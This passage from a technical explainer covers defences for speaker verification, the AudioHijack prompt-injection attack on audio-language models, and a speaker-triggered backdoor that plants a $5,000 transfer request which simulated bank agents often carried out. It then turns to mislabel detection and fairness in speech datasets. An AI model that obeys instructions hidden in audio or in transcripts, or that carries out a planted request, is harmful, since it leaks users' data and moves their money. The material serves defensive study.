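| PnP, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise works as well as learned noise against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier, but it causes more errors on honest callers and fails against an attacker who can plan for it. PnP does much better against the second kind of attacker, though its equal error rate of 9.35% is still about four times the rate for unaltered clips. The two-step version is only about one percentage point better than AudioPure, so its main advantage is speed. It processes ten seconds of speech in about 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for AudioPure.

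A purifier can also detect altered clips. Bai and colleagues compared each clip's similarity score before and after purification and flagged clips whose score changed a lot. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine clips, one-step PnP caught 96.6% of altered ones. Adding plain noise instead caught 94.55%, so most of the benefit again comes from noise of any kind. The attacker in this test didn't know about the purifier.

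Clips designed to get past the two-step version rarely misled the verifier without the purifier, and the equal error rate on them was 2.7%. A bank could therefore add a check by scoring each call with and without purification and requiring both scores to pass. An attacker who learned of this rule could design clips to pass both, but that should be harder than passing one.

### Recordings that contain instructions

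Someone can misuse an audio-language model without imitating anybody's voice. Unlike a speaker verifier, which only accepts or rejects a voice, the model takes in speech and text together and answers questions about them. In some products it can also search the web, send email or operate other software.

The model converts the user's request and the recording the user wants summarised into the same internal form, so it has no dependable way to tell whether speech in the recording is material for the answer or a command. An attacker can exploit this by placing an instruction in a recording that someone else will give to the model. This attack, called prompt injection, differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and controls the whole conversation.

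Chen, Wang and colleagues presented an attack called AudioHijack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The attack makes small changes to a recording that cause the model to behave as if the user had asked for something else, although nobody speaks that instruction aloud. It shapes the changes to resemble the natural echo of a room.

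The tests covered 13 models, including Kimi-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice, and smaller ones such as Gemma-3n and Voxtral-Mini. The attack was meant to cause six kinds of misbehaviour in the models, from refusing the user's request to misusing tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests the attack hadn't been designed around. This matters because an attacker who posts an altered video can't know what people will ask about it.

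The attacker must be able to alter the recording and must know the model's design and parameters. Many developers publish these, or publish a model similar to their commercial one. Chen and colleagues prepared altered recordings on their own computers and used them against commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. The agents made sensitive searches, downloaded files from a source the attacker controlled and emailed out the user's information. A model is probably harder to attack this way if its developer keeps it private and publishes nothing similar.

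Altered audio could reach an assistant through an online video, a participant in a recorded meeting, or a web page or message that the assistant opens by itself. In the last case the user may never hear the recording.

Chen and colleagues reported the flaws to both companies and explored ways of detecting and limiting the attack, but they conclude that these models urgently need defences of their own. The filters for speaker verifiers don't transfer directly, because PnP learns to preserve a speaker's embedding and FraudWhistler measures changes in a similarity score, whereas a defence here has to check whether the assistant is still doing what the user asked. A developer could give the assistant several distorted copies of a recording and compare the actions it proposes, but an attacker could prepare for that, as in the adaptive attacks on FraudWhistler.

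### Why a verified voice isn't permission

An assistant that obeys only its owner's voice can still be exposed to instructions in the audio it processes. Suppose its owner, O'Brien, asks it to summarise an interview. The verifier correctly confirms that O'Brien made the request, but this check does not cover an instruction contained in the interview.

The check can mislead even when every voice is genuine. If the interview is an old broadcast in which O'Brien says "cancel the contract", a verifier would accept his voice, although he isn't asking the assistant to cancel anything. If he does ask the assistant directly to make a payment from his employer's account, he may not have the authority to do so. The software has to establish separately who is speaking, whether that person is giving the assistant an instruction now, and whether they are allowed to give it.

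A developer can turn this into a rule that outside content can inform an answer but can't authorise an action. While the assistant summarises the interview, the software gives it no access to email or payments. If O'Brien then wants to act on something in the summary, the software shows him what it is about to do, including details such as the recipient and the amount, and waits for him to confirm on a separate device. Ordinary program code should enforce the rule. Telling the model to ignore commands in recordings is a much weaker protection, because a hijacked model may not follow that instruction.

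The rule also applies to text. A web page, email or shared document can contain a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's messages, and the assistant should treat that sentence as content rather than as a request. Transcribing a recording doesn't make its contents more trustworthy, so a transcript needs the same restrictions as the audio.

Limiting what an assistant can do prevents some of the harm from recordings that get past a filter. Suppose attackers send 1,000 altered recordings to an assistant and a filter catches 95% of them. Fifty get through, and at AudioHijack's success rates about 40 to 48 would hijack the model. If recordings can't trigger payments, none of these can move money. They can still make the assistant give a false summary or show the user a fraudulent link, which only a filter or a sceptical reader would stop. Planted documents changed a model's answers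 in a similar way in the PoisonedRAG attack.

Limits on actions also make an assistant less convenient. People asked to confirm every small step may start approving requests without reading them, so it makes sense to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying money, deleting files and sending private information outside the organisation.

### When a person's ordinary speech sets off a backdoor

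The backdoors described so far need a trigger that somebody adds to the sound. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, Imperial College London, 2026) showed that the trigger can be a particular person's natural voice. The model misbehaves when that person talks and transcribes everyone else normally.

The attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning and does nothing afterwards. The attacker could be an employee, a compromised supplier or anyone else able to poison that stage of training. Krčo and colleagues first trained each model to distinguish speakers better, then trained it to associate one target speaker's voice with a chosen output while transcribing other people correctly. They used only two minutes of the target's real speech, plus 18 minutes of cloned speech. All the tests used real recordings from other occasions.

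In the main test, the model had to output a fixed phrase in place of whatever the actor Judi Dench said. Whisper and Parakeet only transcribe speech, while the Qwen models are audio-language models. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Dench's clips that set off the backdoor | Other people's clips that set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% |
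| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% |

Dench was an unusually easy target. With four other actors, the backdoor in Whisper-medium worked on between 50% and 68% of clips. When the target was Naomi Watts, 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers with the most similar voices also triggered it. The Qwen models were less selective than the table suggests. On one standard set of recordings by other people, they produced the phrase 19% to 26% of the time.

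People would soon notice a fixed phrase, so Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a negative. This worked in 35% of the clips where such a change was possible. A reader who hadn't heard the recording would have little reason to doubt the transcript.

### From a false transcript to a payment

Many voice assistants use one model to transcribe speech and another to act on the transcript. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to insert a request for a $5,000 transfer into its transcripts of Dench's speech. It did so for 93.2% of her clips according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives 96.9%. They passed some of these transcripts to four AI agents in a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer 47.9% of the time, GPT-4o 57.3%, Claude Sonnet 70.8% and Claude Opus 82.3%.

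These percentages cover only transcripts that contained the false request. If those transcripts were typical, Opus would have made a transfer for about 77% of Dench's clips and Haiku for about 45%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer agents may behave differently. But the request appeared in what looked like the user's own message, so the agents had no outside content to distrust. Restricting what recordings and web pages can trigger wouldn't help either, because the software would treat the request as a live instruction from the user.

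Confirmation through another channel would help. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* recommends it for any voice agent that can move money. Dench would see a transfer she hadn't asked for and could refuse it.

### Why an input filter has nothing to find

With an ordinary trigger, the model receives x + δ, where x is normal speech and δ is a click, whistle or tone that a filter can look for or try to remove. A speaker-activated backdoor responds to a particular person's voice, so δ is zero. Because the recording is genuine and unaltered, it will pass a check of its origin, a voice check and a detector of cloned speech, and a filter could block the backdoor only by blocking that person.

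Everyday distortion doesn't reliably disable the backdoor either. The backdoor still worked on 81.4% of Dench's clips with background noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, and on 83.5% with moderate echo. Limiting the sound to the frequency range of a telephone line reduced the average success rate to 53.2%, but the three training runs differed so much that this average doesn't reliably predict the rate for any one model.

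A defender might have more success checking the output. If software mixed other speech into Dench's recording, a normal transcript would change but a fixed phrase might not. STRIP tests for this lack of change. Comparing the transcript with one from an unrelated supplier's model would probably expose an added payment request, but a single missing "not" would be much harder to spot among the ordinary differences between transcripts. Krčo and colleagues didn't test either check.

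### The two defences in the Imperial College study

The first defence was to fine-tune the compromised model on clean speech, a general measure from the previous section. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked afterwards for two of the actors.

| Model and target | Before | After clean speech from a different collection | After clean speech from the same collection, without the target | After clean speech from the same collection, with the target |
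|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Almost any further training removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium. For the Qwen model, only training on recordings of the target removed it completely for both actors, and a defender usually won't know who the target is. A developer could include clean recordings of the people most likely to be targeted, such as the company's own executives, in the further training.

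The other defence was to disguise every voice before transcription. One method alters the resonances that make a voice distinctive but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation, and it reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 3% and 13%. A second method transcribes the speech and generates it again in a different voice, which reduced the success rate to below 1%. A system that also needs to know who is speaking could check the speaker's identity using the original recording and transcribe the disguised one.

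Disguise is much less effective if the attacker expects it. When Krčo and colleagues included disguised recordings of the target in the poisoned training data, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99% of clips disguised by the first method and 53% to 91% of those disguised by the second. The attacker must prepare for a disguise before releasing the model, so a user who chooses one afterwards and keeps it secret may be better protected.

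Help Net Security also advises users to find out where a model came from and to compare it with the original version. A comparison could reveal a change, because on one standard test the compromised Whisper-medium got 13.2% of words wrong, compared with 6.7% for the original. On another test the rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.2%, which could be mistaken for a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. These tests did not reveal Whisper-medium's backdoor itself, because none of the recordings were of Dench.

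## Testing the filter and deciding what to do with flagged recordings

Ordinary tests missed the backdoor in Whisper-medium, and a test of a filter can likewise miss flaws in the filter if it includes only one kind of wrong label. A developer therefore needs to add several kinds of wrong label to a copy of the data, run the whole filter on it and count how many it catches.

### Planting known errors

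*Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) describes a two-stage test on medical images. The researchers first gave random wrong labels to between 1% and 20% of the images in one dataset, so they knew which labels were wrong. They then ran their detector on another dataset, which had natural errors, and three gastroenterologists reviewed 100 of the images it flagged.

A speech developer can plant labelling errors to measure the filter's recall, which can't be measured on natural errors without knowing how many there are. They can measure its precision by listening to the clips it flags. Flagged clips without planted errors may still have wrong labels, and counting those as false alarms would make the filter look worse than it is.

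| Planted labels | How to make them | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Move clips to names chosen at random | Comparison with other clips under the name |
| Similar voice | Move each clip to the other name whose centroid is closest | The similarity threshold |
| One person | Add clips of one impostor to a name until they outnumber the genuine ones | Centroid methods and counts by name |
| One contributor | Spread false clips over many names but submit them all from one account | Provenance records and counts by account |

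The planted clips should be as long as the real ones. In *OpenSVBench*, the average equal error rate on VoxCeleb recordings fell from 31.2% for half-second clips to 4.7% for three-second clips, so a test that uses only long clips will overstate the filter's accuracy. The planted clips should also go through every check and conversion that outside data does.

Random label errors are the easiest to create but often the least realistic. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) instead used simple rules to produce wrong labels, such as a rule that labelled a film review positive if it contained the word "pleasant". The paper argues that such errors are closer to those of real labelling software. A speech developer could use a weak face recognition network to label recordings with speakers' names and keep its mistakes as test errors.

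*Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) tested one method on both planted and natural errors. They changed 5% of the labels at random in a set of everyday sounds, such as rain and animal calls. Their ranking of suspicious labels had an AUC of 0.996, and a person working down the list had to check 94.6% fewer clips on average than someone checking at random. On a music collection with natural errors in its genre labels, the AUC was only 0.741. The method did better on natural errors in recordings of industrial pumps. None of these tests involved speakers' names.

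### How high recall can hide a successful attack

Suppose a tester plants 10,000 random errors across VoxCeleb2 and also adds 273 clips of one impostor to Conan O'Brien's 182 genuine clips. The random errors come to fewer than two per name, and a centroid filter with a threshold of 0.5 catches 9,500 of them. In the earlier example with 273 false clips, the impostor scored 0.83 against O'Brien's centroid, so all 273 pass. The overall recall is

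$$\frac{9{,}500+0}{10{,}000+273}\approx 92.5\%$$

The filter has 95% recall on the random errors and 0% on the attack. The overall recall does not show this difference, so the tester should report recall for each planted set separately.

Detectors can fail on natural errors for the same reason. In one category of Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs, 1,185 labels were wrong and only 149 were right. Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better there than picking images at random.

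The 273 clips amount to a single test, because they share a voice and mostly pass or fail together. The tester should repeat the attack on many names, including those of people with few clips. Even if the filter stops 30 out of 30 such attacks, its true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

To measure the filter's effect on the trained model, the developer can train four versions, using the original data and the planted data, each with and without filtering. Comparing the two models trained on the original data shows how much filtering worsens the model when there is no attack, and comparing the two trained on the planted data shows how much of the attack the filter stops. The developer should also measure how often each model accepts the impostor as O'Brien, because overall accuracy would hardly change even if the attack worked, as with the relabelled trucks.

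Mistakes in the test labels can also hide the benefit of cleaning. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), three detectors all flagged the same 7,598 of 870,514 labels as suspicious, but removing those examples didn't improve the model. The removed examples made up less than 1% of the data, and the test set also had wrong labels, so some correct answers counted as mistakes. A speech developer needs test recordings in which someone has independently confirmed who is speaking.

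### The October 2025 benchmark

Pickler and colleagues compared label-error detectors by breaking each one down into three choices:

- whether the model that judges an example has trained on it
- how to measure the disagreement between the model's prediction and the label
- how to combine the measurements from different epochs, such as by averaging them or using only the last

A detector that flags more examples will find more errors, so Pickler and colleagues gave every method the same inspection budget. If 20% of the labels were wrong, each method could flag 20% of the examples. They then measured the share of wrong labels it missed. With a budget b and a share η of wrong labels, even a perfect detector misses

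$$1-\frac{b}{\eta}\quad\text{if } b<\eta$$

and none if b is at least η. If 2% of labels are wrong and a team can check only 0.5% of the clips, the team will miss at least 75% of the errors, however good the detector is.

The most reliable combination uses a model that has trained on the examples and averages its probabilities over all epochs. It then calculates a margin:

$$m=\ln\frac{\bar p_k}{\bar p_y}$$

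Here p̄_y is the average probability of the labelled speaker and p̄_k is the average probability of the most likely other speaker. If Tarja Halonen's misfiled clip gets 3% for O'Brien and 60% for Halonen, m is 3.0. A noisy clip of O'Brien might also get 3% for O'Brien but no more than 4% for anyone else, so m would be 0.3. The confidence score that Yuan and colleagues used would be 0.97 for both clips.

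The table compares this combination with one version of confident learning that uses cross-validation.

| Images | Wrong labels | Missed by the margin method | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, random | 9.5% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, each category confused with one other | 17.7% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10N | 9%, made by people | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| Clothing1M | 38%, natural | 28.4% | 38.4% |
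| Food-101N | 19%, natural | 35.1% | 44.7% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, both methods missed more errors when the errors followed a pattern, as an attacker's usually do. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the margin method did slightly better on patterned errors. No combination was best in all 17 tests, but the margin method was always near the top. Tuning it on a small checked sample helped little, and Pickler and colleagues suggest checking more flagged examples instead.

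The 12 datasets contained images or tables of measurements, not audio. They had at most 101 categories each, compared with 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2. Nobody had designed the errors to avoid detection.

### Testers who try to get past the filter

Developers tend to plant the kinds of error they designed their filter to catch. A separate team that knows the filter's networks, thresholds and counting rules should therefore try to get false clips past it, as an adaptive attacker would. In recent adaptive tests, defences that stopped nearly every standard attack often stopped few or none of the attacks designed to get past them.

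The team should work within a real attacker's limits, such as ten accounts and 300 clips, and record how much effort each success took. It shouldn't tell reviewers which names it has chosen, or they may listen to those clips more carefully than usual. After the developer changes the filter, the team has to design new attacks, because repeating the old ones only tests the latest repair. It also has to keep a list of everything it planted so the developer can remove it before the real training run.

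### Groups of speakers and unequal errors

An average error rate can hide a group of speakers whose recordings the filter handles badly. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes a common measure, the largest gap between any two groups:

$$\Delta_{\max}=\max_{g,g'}|E(g)-E(g')|$$

E(g) is the error rate for group g. A developer should calculate the gap separately for correct clips that the filter rejects and for wrong labels that it accepts, because the filter can make few errors of one kind for a group and many of the other.

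Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks trained on VoxCeleb consistently performed worse for women than for men. *InterBias-SV* recommends using percentage points to show how such a gap changes in noise. A ratio to the gap in clean speech is unreliable when the clean-speech gap is close to zero.

The best threshold can also differ for men and women. *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding* (2021) used recordings of 25 men and 15 women from VoxCeleb1. A threshold of 0.30 kept false acceptances to 1% for men, but women needed 0.34. Using 0.34 for everyone raised false rejections of men from 1.3% to 2.3%. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) compared a weighted error score at a shared threshold with the score at each group's own best threshold. On average, the score at the shared threshold was 37% higher for women and 9% higher for men.

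There is less evidence on age. *Speaker Verification Across Ages* (2023) examined how errors change as the gap between two recordings grows, up to 40 years in a Finnish collection, and treated men and women separately because ageing may affect their voices differently. In *OpenSVBench*, pairs that tested ageing had an average equal error rate below 15.5% across 18 public networks. That measures how well a network recognises someone years later, not whether it works worse for older people. Lin and colleagues expect more errors for speakers over 50 but report no measurements.

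The same 18 networks made more errors on accents and dialects, with an average equal error rate of 24.8%. Even the strongest had about 20% to 22%. The accent tests use different collections from the standard VoxCeleb1 test, so accent may not explain all of the increase.

Estevez and Ferrer (2022) made a more controlled comparison in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, using English speech from 159 men of nine nationalities. The systems separated voices reasonably well in every group, but their scores were badly calibrated for accents that were rare in the training data, such as those of French, Italian, Spanish and Indian speakers. With one threshold for all groups, this greatly increased false acceptances. A filter with this fault would keep too many mislabelled clips of these speakers rather than discard too many good ones. Giving each nationality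 equal weight when training the scoring step largely fixed the problem, but Indian speakers no longer benefited when the researchers left them out of that training.

A change of language lowers the scores of true matches, so it tends to cause false rejections. A single threshold can then remove much of the speech that is already scarcest in a dataset.

Suppose a dataset has 95,000 clips in the same language as the speaker's reference and 5,000 in another language, all correctly labelled. The average scores are 0.71 and 0.53, as in the radio recordings in the first section, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12. A threshold of 0.40 rejects about 465 clips (0.5%) from the large group and 700 (13.9%) from the small one. The dataset loses 1.2% of its clips, but 60% of the lost clips come from the small group, whose share falls from 5% to 4.4%. A network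 trained on the remaining clips has less of this speech to learn from, so it may give such clips even lower scores in the next round of cleaning.

The developer can set a separate threshold for each group, but must then know which group each clip belongs to. If contributors report their own group, an attacker can claim to belong to the one with the lowest threshold. The developer can avoid this by sending doubtful clips from small groups to a listener who speaks the language, but this costs more.

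### What to do with a flagged recording

| Choice | Most suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Similar clips are plentiful | Losing speech from small groups |
| Change the name | A trusted recording confirms who is speaking | Moving an attacker's clip to a new target |
| Keep the audio without the name | The training doesn't use names | Leaving altered sound in the data |
| Hold it for a listener | The clip is valuable or a miss would be serious | High cost and human mistakes |
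| Exclude the contributor | A listener has confirmed several false clips | Excluding an honest person |

Automatic relabelling gives an attacker another way to plant clips in the dataset. The attacker could add a keyboard click to a clone of O'Brien's voice and upload it under another person's name. The filter would detect the mismatch, identify the voice as O'Brien's and move the clip to his name. The planted clip would then look like a correction made by the developer's software.

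Networks such as XLS-R learn from speech that isn't labelled with speakers' names, so a flagged clip may still be useful for training them. But removing the name doesn't remove any trigger in the sound or show that the speaker agreed to this use.

Listeners also make mistakes. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of Tamil phone calls, one listener judged whether the caller had finished speaking in 197 clips and got three wrong. All seven of the project's labellers had given the opposite answer on those three clips, and listening again showed that the labellers were right. The project keeps corrected answers in one file and recalculates its results from it. A speech developer who did the same could correct a reviewer's mistake without searching for every figure it affected.

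Excluding contributors based on their number of flags can be unfair to some speakers. If the filter falsely flags 1% of good clips at random, an honest contributor with 200 clips has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting ten or more flags. At the 13.9% rate in the language example, the same contributor would get about 28 flags and almost certainly be excluded under a ten-flag limit. Before excluding anyone, the developer should compare the contributor's count with those of similar speakers and have someone listen to several of the clips.

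### Weighing the cost of review

Suppose it costs c to check one flagged clip, the clip has a probability p of being poisoned, and a listener recognises poison with probability d. Checking is cheaper than keeping the clip unchecked if the harm H from a missed poisoned clip satisfies

$$H>\frac{c}{p\,d}$$

In the earlier example where 0.1% of labels were wrong, the filter flagged 1,094 clips, of which 95 were mislabelled. If a check takes one minute at $30 an hour, c is $0.50. If all 95 are poisoned and the listener recognises 90% of them, checking is worthwhile when each miss would cost more than about $6.40.

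The developer could also delete all 1,094 clips, which would remove the 95 bad ones along with 999 good ones. If a good clip costs $0.20 to replace, replacing the good ones would cost about $200, compared with $547 for checking all 1,094. If the clips are in a rare language and cost $5 each to replace, replacing them would cost nearly $5,000, so checking is much cheaper.

In a targeted attack, the harm depends on how many clips get through. Suppose the 95 clips put an impostor's voice under one bank customer's name, the attack needs 50 clips to work, and its success would cost the bank $100,000. Missing one clip could cost $100,000 if it is the fiftieth, but a listener who catches 90% would leave only about ten, too few for the attack to work. If there is a 1% chance that the flagged clips are such an attack, keeping them all has an expected cost of $1,000, nearly twice the cost of checking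 them. Sorting the flags by name first could save most of the checking, because 95 flags under one name would stand out and the listener might need only ten clips to confirm the problem.

### Records and the privacy of reference voices

A developer may discover a bad source months after training. Finding everything that came from it requires a record for each clip of:

- the original address or supplier, the download date and the file's hash
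- the account that contributed it
- every change to the recording or label, and who made it
- the filter's version, scores and decision, and any reviewer's decision
- the dataset versions that include it and the models trained on them

The list of models matters because deleting a clip from a dataset doesn't remove what a finished model has learned from it. The developer has to retrain every affected model. If 50 models vote and each account's data goes to only one of them, removing an account means retraining only that model.

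Keeping reference recordings creates a security risk. A thief who copies them gets speech with confirmed names, which is ideal for cloning, and people can't change their voices as they would a password. Storing only embeddings reduces the risk, but an embedding can still help to identify the speaker in other recordings, and cloning software can use it to imitate the voice. One reason to keep the audio is that embeddings from different networks can't be compared, so a developer who switches networks needs the recordings to compute new ones.

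The law limits this storage in some places. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process biometric data used to identify people. The Biometric Information Privacy Act in Illinois explicitly covers voiceprints and requires a written release from the person. It also requires a company to destroy the data once it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

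The checks can reveal private information. Grouping recordings by voice may show that two anonymous accounts belong to one person. Testing whether error rates differ between groups of speakers requires personal details such as age, sex and accent. Lin and colleagues note that Common Voice contributors describe their accents in their own words. They plan to have software sort these descriptions into categories and then have a person check the results.

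A developer can store references separately from the training data, restrict who may run comparisons and delete the references after the last check. After deleting them, the developer cannot recheck old clips with a better network but can still keep the scores and decisions from earlier checks.
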